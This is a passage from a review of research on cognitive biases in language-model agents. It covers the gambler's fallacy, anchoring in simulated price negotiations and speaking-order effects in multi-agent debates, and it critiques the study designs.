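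CogBias adds little to this evidence. Huang and colleagues place the gambler's fallacy in a family of biases concerned with how the form of information affects judgement, but the baseline score they report for that family measures whether a model's choice between two options depends on their order. The scores of 30% to 66% are therefore rates of order bias, not of the gambler's fallacy.

### Chasing losses

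Gamblers chase losses when they keep betting, or raise their stakes, to win back what they have lost. The gambler's fallacy can lead to this, since players who think a win is due have a reason to bet more. But players may also chase losses because they want to break even, or because someone has set them a target they can reach only with a large win.

An agent might double its stake after every loss. If it starts at $1 and loses six times in a row, it has lost $63 and stakes $64 on the seventh bet. Winning that bet leaves it $1 ahead overall. An agent can follow this strategy while correctly stating that the chance of winning never changes. Its mistake is taking a growing risk for a small gain, not misjudging the odds.

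On a machine that returns an average of 90 cents per dollar staked, players lose money on average whatever they believe about their chances. Larger stakes after losses, or frequent bankruptcies, are therefore evidence of costly gambling but not of the fallacy. To test for the fallacy, an experimenter would ask the agent for its chance of winning before every bet and check whether the answer rises during a losing streak. If the stakes rise but the stated chance stays the same, the agent is chasing losses without the fallacy.

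The distinction also matters for groups. Agents that share a bankroll might encourage one another to recover a loss and raise their stakes faster than a lone agent would. This would be a harmful effect of interaction, but it wouldn't show that conversation had changed the agents' beliefs about chance.

### When the experimenter supplies the fallacy

An experimenter can also *induce* the fallacy by writing it into an agent's prompt. For example, one agent in a simulated medical team might have instructions to consider a disease less likely because the last three patients had it. If the team then makes more wrong diagnoses than a team without the instruction, the instruction has caused harm, but this doesn't show that the bias would emerge without it.

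Wu and colleagues used a similar method to plant a preference for male or female students. Such experiments can measure how well a team resists a biased member. They are less informative when every agent has the same instruction, because the team may fail only because its members followed it. It is more useful to instruct one agent and compare the others' answers with those they give without that agent. If their answers move towards the fallacy, the bias has spread through the conversation, although it still came from the prompt.

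Medical cases need particular care because they are often not independent. During an influenza outbreak, three cases in a row are a reason to expect a fourth, so an agent would be right to raise its estimate and might be making an error if it didn't. The case descriptions therefore have to rule out contagion and a shared cause. Otherwise there is no clear standard for measuring the fallacy.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect of conversation

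None of these studies compares the same agents with and without the chance to discuss a streak. Researchers could make that comparison in a betting game with free-running agents.

A random number generator should toss the coin. If a language model did it and switched between heads and tails 71% of the time, betting against the last result would win 71% of the time and would be a good strategy, not a fallacy. Betting against a run may also be sensible in a simulated stock market, because the agents' own trades move the price and one price change can affect the next. Agents could instead trade a lottery ticket whose value depends on a fresh toss.

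Every group would see 20 past tosses with ten heads and ten tails. Half the groups would see a sequence ending in six heads, and the other half would see the heads and tails in a mixed order. An agent that suspected a biased coin and judged only by the totals would reach the same conclusion in both cases, so a difference between the two halves would have to come from the order of the tosses.

All members of a group should see the same history. If eight agents each watched a different set of five tosses, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one saw five identical results (1 − (15/16)^8). That agent might mention the streak to the others, and the group would then react to streaks more often than a lone agent simply because it encountered more of them.

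Each agent would first state privately how likely tails is on the next toss. Half the groups with each history would then discuss the bet for several rounds, with no instruction to favour either side. In the rest, the agents would reconsider the same number of times without reading any messages. All agents would then state the probability again in private, so that merely going along with the group would not count. The effect of conversation would be:

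(T_run − T_mixed) − (S_run − S_mixed)

Here T is the average final probability of tails in the groups that talked, and S is the same average in the silent groups. Suppose T is 57% after the run and 50% after the mixed history, while S is 51% and 50%. Conversation would then have added six percentage points to a one-point bias, which is amplification. If S were 50% in both cases, the seven-point effect would be emergence.

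The experimenter would also record each group's bet and compare it with the silent groups' majority votes. This measure needs many groups, because members of a group influence one another and so each group counts as only one observation. At the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter would need nearly 400 groups with each history to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of groups that bet on tails. Isolating the part of the rise due to conversation would take more groups, because it also requires subtracting the silent groups' rise.

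If the talking groups were more biased, their transcripts could help explain why. One agent might claim that tails was due and persuade the rest, or several might make the claim independently. Further conversations with a scripted peer that always makes the claim would show how readily an agent accepts it.

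## Anchoring by the first offer in price negotiations

Researchers have tested anchoring in conversations between agents, but not the gambler's fallacy. Buyer agents pay more when the seller agent has instructions to open with a high price. This looks like anchoring, but a high opening price can also give the buyer information, and the instruction changed other things about the seller besides its opening price.

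### A number in the prompt

A model's estimate often moves towards a number in its prompt even when no other agent is present. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a game in which people predict temperatures, share prices and similar quantities. Each question came with one hint, usually a relevant fact such as last Sunday's temperature. The model answered each question 30 times with a low anchor added and 30 times with a high one. Most of the anchors were further facts, but in 12 questions they were predictions attributed to named experts from the game.

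GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions. The experts' predictions had the most consistent influence. In one question, the two predictions differed by 16, and the average answers differed by 12.7 for GPT-4 and 15.3 for GPT-4o. An expert's prediction is evidence, so some movement towards it is reasonable. But GPT-4o gave almost all the weight to whichever prediction it received, although it also had the factual hint.

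Lou and Sun tried four changes to the prompt on these 12 questions. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, to state general principles before answering, to reflect on their answers and correct them, or to ignore the prediction. None of the changes reliably reduced the effect. When GPT-4o was told to ignore the prediction, its average answers to the same question were still 15.6 apart.

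Giving GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better, but only for the eight questions where one prediction was above its unanchored answer and the other below. In the other four, both predictions were on the same side and the answer stayed shifted. For example, GPT-4 answered 6 without predictions and 10 with both. Opposite anchors therefore seem to cancel out without making the model less sensitive to either.

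*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a new set of 100 questions. In 60 of the questions, the model first answers whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor and then estimates it, as in the classic human experiments. For example, one question is whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, followed by how many it has. In the other 40, the prompt contains an unrelated number before the question. For example, the result of a slot machine comes before a question about the weight of a pelican.

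A question of the first kind counted as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index exceeded 0.4. A question of the second kind, which used an unrelated number, counted if the answers changed significantly and by more than 20% on average. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to about 61% for a very small Qwen2.5. GPT-4o was anchored on 37% of the first kind and 13% of the second, so an irrelevant number had less influence.

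These percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the bias. A model with an index of 0.35 on every question of the first kind would score 0%. Both measures also ignore the direction of the change, so a model that moved away from an anchor could count as anchored.

Huang, Bie and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the percentage of anchored questions.

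| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| A request to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Another turn to improve the answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Setting a standard for the answer before giving it | 24.7 | 40.8 |

The last remedy helped Llama considerably. For Qwen, it reduced anchoring on the higher-or-lower questions from 43% to 35% but increased it on the unrelated numbers from 35% to 50%. The extra turn made both models somewhat worse, which is another reason to give a lone agent as many turns as the agents in a conversation get.

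Huang, Bie and colleagues studied where in a model the anchor has its effect. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, then restored parts of the normal run's internal activity to see which brought back the original answer. The anchor's influence was concentrated in the first half of the model's layers. They concluded that anchoring is shallow and that further reasoning can dilute it, but this analysis used only ten questions and one small model.

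### Sellers with instructions to open high

The most direct test of anchoring between agents is in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A seller agent and a buyer agent negotiated over 161 items from a dataset based on Craigslist, a classified-ads website. Each agent was given its own target price but not the other's. The buyer's prompt allowed it to pay more if the item was really good or came with other benefits. The agents had at most 20 turns to agree.

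Each pair of agents negotiated under three conditions:

- In the *baseline*, neither agent had instructions about anchoring.
- In the *anchoring* condition, the seller's prompt explained the anchoring effect and told it to "make an initial offer higher than the target price". It didn't specify how much higher.
- In the *warned-buyer* condition, the seller had the same instruction, but the buyer's prompt described the tactic and suggested three responses: keep its own target in mind, make a low counteroffer and ask the seller to justify the price.

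Takenami and colleagues ran 322 negotiations per condition with GPT-4o, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, using the same model for both agents. They scored each agent's *utility* from the agreed price. For this purpose they assumed that the seller's lowest acceptable price lay 30% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's target, and the buyer's highest acceptable price 70% of the way:

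seller's utility = (agreed price − seller's minimum) ÷ (seller's target − seller's minimum)

buyer's utility = (buyer's maximum − agreed price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − buyer's target)

For an apartment with targets of $1,530 and $2,550, these limits are $1,836 and $2,244. An agreed price of $2,150 gives the seller a utility of 0.44 and the buyer 0.13. The agents never learned these limits, so a negative score doesn't mean the buyer broke an instruction.

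The two utilities always add up to about 0.57, so they contain the same information as the price. Converted back, the average agreed price lay this far from the buyer's target (0%) towards the seller's (100%):

| Model | Baseline | Anchoring | Warned buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The instruction to anchor raised the price by 26 to 44 percentage points, and the warning removed only part of this increase. All differences between conditions were statistically significant. However, these averages give cheap items the same weight as expensive ones. One item, a stool, had targets of $13 and $15, so a sale at $16 would count as 150%.

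Each agent also completed a 16-question survey about its satisfaction with the outcome, its own conduct, the process and the relationship. Buyers' satisfaction fell slightly or rose when the seller anchored. GPT-4o buyers, for example, rated the process 5.42 out of 7 with anchoring and 5.30 without. Takenami and colleagues suggest that buyers saw the reduction from a high opening price as a success, as people also do.

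But the ratings depend on when the model gives them. GPT-4 sellers surveyed after their own negotiations rated the outcome 4.98 with anchoring and 4.60 without. When GPT-4 answered the same survey again from the saved transcripts, the seller ratings were no longer higher with anchoring (4.91, against 4.99 without). This inconsistency makes the prices better evidence than the surveys.

Personality had no detectable effect on how much utility the buyer lost when the seller anchored. Takenami and colleagues gave the agents random mixtures of adjectives, such as "very timid" or "a bit imaginative", based on five standard personality traits. They then correlated each of the buyer's traits with this loss. The correlations for six models ranged from −0.09 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

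### One apartment, turn by turn

Two negotiations over the apartment show how the price rose. GPT-4o played both agents, with the same personalities and target prices each time.

| Turn | Baseline | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's opening price | $2,550 | $2,750 |
| Buyer's first offer | $1,530 | $1,530 |
| Seller's second price | $2,300 | $2,650 |
| Buyer's second offer | $1,900 | About $1,900 |
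| Seller's third price | $2,150 | $2,450 |
| Buyer's response | Accepts | Accepts |

The buyer's first two offers were nearly the same in both negotiations, so the higher opening price didn't visibly raise them. The seller, however, cut its price by only $100 on its second turn in the anchoring condition, compared with $250 in the baseline.

In the anchoring condition, the buyer also accepted a price about $550 above its own last offer, compared with $250 in the baseline. This could be the effect of the anchor, but the two deals weren't equivalent. When the seller proposed $2,450, it also raised the possibility of including utilities and a more flexible lease, which it hadn't done in the baseline. The buyer's instructions explicitly allowed it to pay more for such benefits.

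The opening price rose by $200 and the agreed price by $300. If the buyer and seller had met halfway between their opening positions, the agreed price would have risen by only $100. One pair of negotiations can't establish a general pattern, but the seller's smaller first concession and the extra benefits probably contributed to the result.

### Separating bias from information

Takenami and colleagues show that instructing a seller to anchor raises the price, but not how much of the rise is due to bias in the buyer or whether sellers would anchor without the instruction. The instruction told the seller to gain an advantage in the negotiation, which may have made it less willing to concede at every stage.

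A buyer can also learn about the lowest price a seller will accept from the seller's opening price. Suppose the buyer thinks this minimum is equally likely to be $1,800 or $2,200, and expects 30% of sellers with the lower minimum and 60% of those with the higher one to open at $2,750. After an opening of $2,750, the higher minimum is twice as likely as the lower one, so the buyer's expected value for the minimum should rise from $2,000 to about $2,067.

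This explanation is less convincing for the part of the increase that remained when buyers were warned. Warned buyers knew that the opening price was deliberately inflated, but the average price was still 15 to 31 points above the baseline. However, they didn't know how inflated it was, and they still faced a seller instructed to seek an advantage. The warning also came with bargaining advice, so the experiment can't show whether knowing about the tactic would have helped on its own.

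In a better experiment, the opening price would be random, and a scripted seller would make the same later offers regardless of it. Some buyers would learn that a random number generator had chosen the opening price, and others would believe that the seller had chosen it. After seeing the opening price, each buyer would privately estimate the lowest price the seller would accept.

| Who the buyer thinks chose the opening | Median estimate after $2,550 | Median estimate after $2,850 | Index |
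|---|---|---|---|
| A random number generator | $2,000 | $2,060 | 0.20 |
| The seller | $2,000 | $2,120 | 0.40 |

With these invented results, the 0.20 in the first row would be bias, because a random price carries no information about the seller. The further 0.20 in the second row would come from the buyer's belief that the seller chose the price. The experimenter could measure how much of that further response was justified by using sellers whose opening offers depend on their minimum prices in a known way and comparing the buyer's estimates with the correct ones.

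To find out whether the negotiation added to the bias, the experimenter would also need estimates from a single model that read the same prices in a note and did not negotiate.

### Reasoning models as buyers

Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, might resist anchors better. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models in SynAnchors, were anchored on the smallest shares of questions, 22% and 25%. GPT-4o was anchored on 27%, and it did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 when the anchor was an unrelated number. The reasoning models also differed from the others in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

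Takenami and colleagues replaced the buyer with a reasoning model and kept the same seller. They compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, and QwQ with Qwen2.5, the model Alibaba developed it from. The table shows how far the agreed price rose above each buyer's own baseline, in percentage points on the scale used earlier.

| Buyer | Anchoring | Warned buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 22 |
| o1 | 28 | 14 |
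| Qwen2.5 | 29 | 14 |
| QwQ | 18 | 0 |

Without a warning, o1 resisted the tactic no better than GPT-4o. It reduced the effect only when its prompt described the tactic and how to respond. QwQ reduced the effect with or without this warning, and with it paid no more than in its baseline. Reasoning therefore helped QwQ consistently, but it may have helped o1 mainly to use the advice.

The reasoning models also bargained better in the baseline, where the seller had no instruction to anchor. The average baseline price was about 55% of the way to the seller's target with o1 as the buyer, compared with 73% with GPT-4o. A lower final price is therefore not enough to show that a buyer is less anchored, and each buyer's price has to be compared with its own baseline.

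In the apartment example, the seller opened at $2,850 with both a warned GPT-4o and a warned o1. GPT-4o offered $1,530, $1,900 and $2,100, then accepted $2,400. After mentioning its budget of $1,530, o1 offered $1,800, $1,850 and $1,950, and the seller accepted the last offer. o1 raised its offers in smaller steps, which may explain much of the $450 difference between the final prices.

These results are compatible with Lou and Sun's experiment, in which step-by-step prompts failed. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning is different from training a model to reason at length. Lou and Sun also used predictions that the models could treat as expert evidence, and more reasoning wouldn't necessarily make a model dismiss it.

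### Do stronger models exploit anchoring?

More capable models could be better at resisting anchors, or better at using them against weaker models. The evidence from models tested alone is mixed. Larger models were generally less anchored in SynAnchors, but Lou and Sun found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved towards the anchors more consistently than GPT-3.5, whose answers varied more at random.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, looked for anchoring in two leading models of late 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. Each model played both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations. The seller's valuation was between 20 and 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer's between 60 and 80. The seller always made the first offer.

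Ríos and colleagues put the opening and final prices on a scale from 0, the seller's valuation, to 1, the buyer's. The correlation between the two prices was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. They took this as evidence that anchoring persists in more capable models.

But the scale can create such a correlation by itself. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every deal closes at 45. Neither price changes, so the opening price can't explain any difference between the final prices. On the scale, however, both prices are lower when the valuations are higher, and their correlation is above 0.9. This is a realistic concern because many sellers did open at 50, whatever their valuation.

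The buyers also usually obtained only small reductions from the opening price. Weak bargaining could produce this result without anchoring. A buyer that values an item at 70 gains 20 by accepting a price of 50 and may prefer this to the risk of losing the deal. To test for anchoring, the experimenter would have to vary the opening price while keeping the buyer's and seller's valuations fixed.

Ríos and colleagues call the sellers' preference for 50 and other multiples of five "semantic anchoring". This isn't anchoring as this reference defines it, because no earlier number influences the seller's choice of 50. The preference could still be costly, since a seller that opens at 50 can earn at most 30 on an item it values at 20 and 10 on one it values at 40.

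In matches between six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4.1 mini earned little in either role. Claude did well as a seller but badly as a buyer. In another game, one agent proposes how to divide a resource, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Gemini kept 83 units on average when it made the proposals to GPT-4.1 mini.

These results support the concern that stronger models will take advantage of weaker ones, but they don't show whether anchoring plays a part. Ríos and colleagues tested for anchoring only when a model negotiated with itself. Gemini might win because it opens higher, makes smaller concessions or judges better when to accept. If a scripted seller made the same random opening offers to all six models, the experimenter could see whether the models that lose most are also the easiest to anchor.

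### Agents anchored by their own proposals

Agents in a mobile network might negotiate over shared equipment instead of a price. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents that divide radio bandwidth and computing capacity. One represents ordinary broadband traffic, and the other traffic that needs very short and reliable delays. Each must keep its delays within a limit while using as little power as possible. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) reported an earlier version of this experiment, in which the agents divided only bandwidth.

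The anchor here is the agent's own first proposal, not the other agent's. Each agent uses a simulation of the network to estimate the resources it needs, adds a 5% safety margin and asks for roughly that amount. The two agents then revise their proposals for up to five rounds. Chergui and colleagues describe anchoring as a force that pulls each revision back towards the first proposal:

next proposal = current proposal + adjustment − γ × (current proposal − first proposal)

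γ measures the strength of the pull. Suppose an agent first asks for 40 MHz of bandwidth and the adjustment is −2 MHz each round. Without anchoring, it would ask for 30 MHz after five rounds. With γ at 0.25, it would still ask for about 34 MHz.

The equation is an analogy for the agents' behavior, not evidence that they behave this way. To measure how much the opening proposal affects the outcome, an experimenter would have to vary that proposal while keeping the agent, its needs and its opponent the same, then compare the results.

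Their remedy is to choose the first proposal at random from a *Weibull distribution*, a bell-like curve that can lean to one side, cut off to exclude extreme requests. The most likely request is 90% of the estimated need for the broadband agent and 98% for the other. The broadband agent's requests can go as low as 60%, while the other agent's never fall below 85%.

In 200 trials with a small model of about one billion parameters, the random proposals saved up to 25% of energy relative to the network's maximum power consumption. The text doesn't give the equivalent saving for the fixed proposals, so the benefit of removing the anchor could be much smaller than 25%. Both methods kept delays within the limits, although the average delay was longer with the random proposals.

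The remedy lowers the first proposal as well as randomising it. With these settings, the broadband agent would ask for about 89% of its estimated need on average, compared with roughly 105% under the fixed method, so it might save energy simply because it starts lower. Testing a fixed first proposal at 89% would show how much the randomness adds.

The paper's theory gives another reason to suspect that the lower start explains the result. If the two first proposals together exceed the available capacity, the agents have to make cuts and may break their delay limits. Chergui and colleagues argue that a low request can then work better than one close to the ideal amount, because it leaves room for the other agent. A low request has this advantage whether or not the agent is anchored.

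The experiment also has no single-agent baseline, such as an agent that revises its request for five rounds using only the simulation. An agent might stay close to its own first proposal even without an opponent.

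## The influence of the first speaker in agent debates

In a sequential debate, the first agent answers before reading anything from the others, and its answer could then anchor theirs. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found that debates settled on a stronger model's answer much more often when it spoke before two weaker models than when it spoke after them. They call this first-speaker bias. But a stronger model that speaks last may face two opponents who already agree, so conformity could explain part of the result. Other experiments have found that later speakers have an advantage, or that the effect of order fades, and differences between the protocols can explain much of the disagreement.

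### Two weaker agents and a stronger one

Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model debated each multiple-choice question. The three agents answered in a fixed order for four rounds, and each could read all earlier messages. The majority answer in the last round became the group's answer.

Xu and colleagues ran every debate in two speaking orders, weak-weak-strong and strong-weak-weak. They paired each of five weaker models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, with each of two stronger ones, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. The 798 questions came from four sets: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra problems). Testing the ten model combinations on all four sets gave 40 matched comparisons in which only the speaking order changed.

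Every model also answered every question alone, and Xu and colleagues used these answers to define influence. They counted only the questions on which the stronger and weaker models disagreed when alone and the debate ended on one of their two answers. These were about 45% of the total.

stronger agent's influence = debates that adopted its answer ÷ debates that adopted either side's answer

Suppose the two models disagree on 50 of 100 questions, and the group settles on a third answer in five of those debates. If the group adopts the stronger model's answer in 27 of the remaining 45 and the weaker model's in 18, the stronger model's influence is 60% and the weaker model's is 40%.

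The measure doesn't depend on whether the adopted answer is correct. It also uses the answers that the models gave when asked alone, so an agent can lose a debate in which it never stated its own answer.

### How much the order mattered

The table gives the averages over the ten combinations, in percent.

| Questions | Influence, strong first | Influence, strong last | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last |
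|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.8 | 53.6 | 60.7 | 58.6 |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4 | 73.3 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| All | 79.8 | 58.8 | 68.8 | 66.4 |

In all 40 cells, the stronger agent had more influence when it spoke first. The average difference was 21 percentage points, with a range from almost nothing to 59. When the stronger agent spoke first, accuracy was higher in 30 cells, lower in eight and the same in two, with an average gain of 2.3 points. Both averages are statistically significant. However, the cells share questions and use only two stronger models, both from Google, so they are less varied than 40 separate experiments would be.

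Speaking order mattered most on SuperGPQA, where the groups made the most mistakes, and least on the algebra problems, where they made the fewest. It also mattered more when the models were closer in ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 73% influence when it spoke first and 48% when it spoke last, so the weaker side won slightly more than half of those last disagreements. The more capable Gemini 3 Flash had 87% influence when it spoke first and 69% when it spoke last.

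Accuracy changed much less than influence. A 21-point shift on 45% of the questions means that the groups chose the stronger model's answer on roughly 9 or 10 more questions in every hundred, but they got only about two more right. On the rest, either both answers must have been wrong, or losses on questions where the weaker model was right must have offset gains on others.

Xu and colleagues didn't compare the debates with a vote among agents that never talk, but its result is easy to estimate. They ran the models at temperature 0, which makes the output nearly the same every time, so the two weaker copies would almost always vote together. The stronger model's influence would be close to zero, and the group's accuracy would be close to the weaker models' average of 41%. Debate was far more accurate than that in either speaking order. The stronger agent gained less from the discussion when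 it spoke last, but the discussion still helped.

The debates also scored higher than the stronger models did alone, which averaged 62%. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since a lone model answered once and a debate had twelve messages.

### The first answer or two against one?

In the weak-weak-strong order, the stronger agent reads two messages before it gives its first answer. If that answer differs from the one it would have given alone, the agent could be anchored on the first message or conforming to a majority of two. Asch's subjects erred far more often against two opponents than against one, so the number of opposing agents may matter a great deal.

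Written out over four rounds, with S for the stronger agent and W for a weaker one, the two orders are more alike than they first appear:

- Strong first: S W W S W W S W W S W W
- Strong last: W W S W W S W W S W W S

Without its first two messages, the second order follows the same pattern as the first, so the two orders differ only at the start and the end. At the start, the stronger agent has two messages to read in the second order and none in the first. At the end, the weaker agents cast their final votes after four messages from the stronger agent in one order and three in the other. The extra message probably matters little, because in a pilot with 50 GPQA questions most of the gains in agreement and accuracy came by the fourth round. The two opening messages are therefore the likelier cause.

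One debate shows how weaker agents that speak first could lead a group to a wrong answer. The question was how engineers choose the profile dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the choice depends on the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two copies of a smaller Gemini model spoke first and answered that it depends on the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them in its first message, and the group kept the wrong answer to the end. The correct answer never came up in the debate, so the weaker agents had no chance to accept or reject it.

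The prompt's wording may contribute to this. It tells agents to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and to give an updated answer, apparently even when an agent hasn't answered yet. An agent that had to write down its own answer before reading the others' might give it up less easily.

Xu and colleagues never put the stronger agent in the middle, either in the main experiment or in the appendices. They kept the two weaker agents next to each other so that the second always replied directly to the first. This keeps the comparison simple, but it omits the order that would help most in interpreting the results.

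| Order | Messages the stronger agent reads before its first answer | Its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong-weak-weak | 0 | 79.8% |
| Weak-strong-weak | 1 | Not tested |
| Weak-weak-strong | 2 | 58.8% |

If the first answer acts as an anchor and the second has no further effect, the stronger agent's influence when it speaks in the middle should be close to 59%. If the stronger agent yields only when two other agents agree, its influence in that position should be closer to 80%.

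The overall figure could still mislead, because the last weaker agent would now read the stronger agent's message before giving its own first answer. That could raise the stronger agent's influence even if the anchor's effect were unchanged. A better measure would be how often the stronger agent keeps its own answer in its first message, since the last agent cannot affect that. A further test could use scripted peers, with the stronger agent reading one wrong answer and then a second message that agrees with it, disagrees with it or takes no side. Comparing these cases would separate the effect of a second opinion from the effect of more text.

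### Making the stronger agent less agreeable

Xu and colleagues then looked for a way to help a stronger agent that speaks last. They gave agents prompts based on agreeableness, one of the five standard personality traits. The low-agreeableness prompt told an agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. The high-agreeableness prompt told it to accommodate the others and favour compromise. All these debates used the weak-weak-strong order. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from debates without such a prompt.

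| Prompt | Stronger agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Stronger agent more agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weaker agents less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weaker agents more agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |

Making the stronger agent less agreeable recovered a little under half of the influence it lost by speaking last and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Accuracy rose most on SuperGPQA, by 3.7 points, and fell slightly on the algebra problems.

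Giving the stronger agent more influence did not always improve accuracy. When Xu and colleagues also made the weaker agents more agreeable, the stronger agent's influence rose further, from 68% to 71%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weaker agents are sometimes right, and the group loses their correct answers if they give way too easily.

The low-agreeableness prompt works only if someone knows which agent is stronger, and that person can usually let the stronger agent speak first instead. Doing so gave an accuracy of 68.8% with no special prompt, slightly better than the 68.1% from the best personality prompt. Low agreeableness is therefore mainly useful when the speaking order is fixed.

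It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from personality. The prompt contains a direct instruction not to give way, which might work just as well without mentioning a trait. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, Xu and colleagues named the trait but left out the instruction. Low agreeableness in the stronger agent still raised its influence, from about 80% to 83%, but accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 74.4% for the same models without a personality prompt and 75.3% with the full prompt. These differences are only a few questions, so they are weak evidence either way.

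Xu and colleagues also tested extraversion, and their results suggest that adding any personality prompt can change the outcome. Whichever side received the prompt lost three to four points of influence, whether the prompt made it more extraverted or less. The template itself may have caused this, for example because it describes the agent's other traits as neutral. A prompt with every trait set to neutral would have been a better control than no prompt. If such a prompt also lowers influence, the benefit of low agreeableness is larger than the table shows.

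### Why later answers can count for more

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, studied debates of the usual form, in which all agents answer independently before they read one another's answers. They changed only the order in which those answers appeared in the text. Their findings seem to contradict the first-speaker result, but they did not come from sequential debates.

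Putting the correct answers last often raised accuracy. With ten agents based on a very small Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 41% in the usual order to 64%. GPT-4o mini improved only from 87% to 90%. In a test with up to 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to the same question, the outcome tended to favour whichever group came later, even if its answers were wrong.

In these debates, the agents have already given their first answers, so order can only change how much weight a reader gives to each. In a sequential debate, order also affects which answers the agents give.

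A preference for recent messages can produce a first-speaker advantage. Suppose each agent repeats the latest message it has read. The first speaker then wins every debate, because no other answer enters the conversation. So the results of Xu and colleagues don't establish that agents give special weight to the first message they read. The stronger agent may instead be following the message just before its own.

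Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to use the effect when nobody knows the correct answer, which is to put the answer with the most agreement last. This raised the small Qwen model's score on the logic puzzles from 41% to 50%, well short of what the correct order achieved. The method may also strengthen a mistake that most agents share.

Later speakers can also have an advantage because they know more. In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three agents planned a day trip together by proposing itineraries and voting on them. Each meeting ran three times, with every agent speaking in a different position each time. When the agents' preferences were compatible, position made no significant difference. When they conflicted, the groups accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first.

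Kikuta suggests that later speakers could use the earlier proposals and votes to work out what the others wanted. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for their views. Learning what the others want before making a proposal is a sensible use of information and resembles neither anchoring nor conformity. Kikuta also measures how often a group accepts a proposal, rather than whether an agent's initial view survives the discussion.

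The first speaker can lose privacy by giving later speakers information. In *CalBench* (2026), agents had to schedule meetings without revealing too much about their calendars. First speakers scored 4.71 on its measure of excess privacy loss and later speakers 3.78, but speaking first had little effect on the quality of the schedule.

Speaking early and speaking late can each bring advantages in the same group. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) describes simulations of human groups that meet repeatedly. People who spoke early had more influence on that discussion, but people who spoke late could use what they had heard to give better estimates. Others came to see the late speakers as more accurate and gave them more weight in later discussions. Agents that remember one another's performance might develop the same pattern, but agents in a single four-round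 debate have little opportunity to do so.

### Debates with assigned positions

A debate between two agents has no majority to conform to. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had one agent defend a proposition, such as making all museums free, and another oppose it, each trying to convince the other. The experiment was mainly about incivility, and in many of the debates they told one agent to be toxic. Across three models, the agent that spoke first won 58% to 69% of the time, whichever side it was on.

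Opening a debate can therefore be an advantage even when no other agent takes the same side. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest two possible causes, anchoring and sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them. But the first speaker also has a head start because its arguments are read first. Suppose each agent would give in after reading four of the other's arguments. The second speaker would always reach that limit first, so the first speaker would win every debate without any anchoring. Real agents are less regular, and the advantage would be smaller. If both agents wrote each message before reading the other's, neither would have the head start, and any remaining advantage would need another explanation.

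In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) found that the influence of speaking order can fade during a debate. A Republican, a Democrat and a politically neutral agent gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and then made closing remarks. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored each agent's attitude in every round from 1 to 7. The researchers tried all six orders and found significant differences on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

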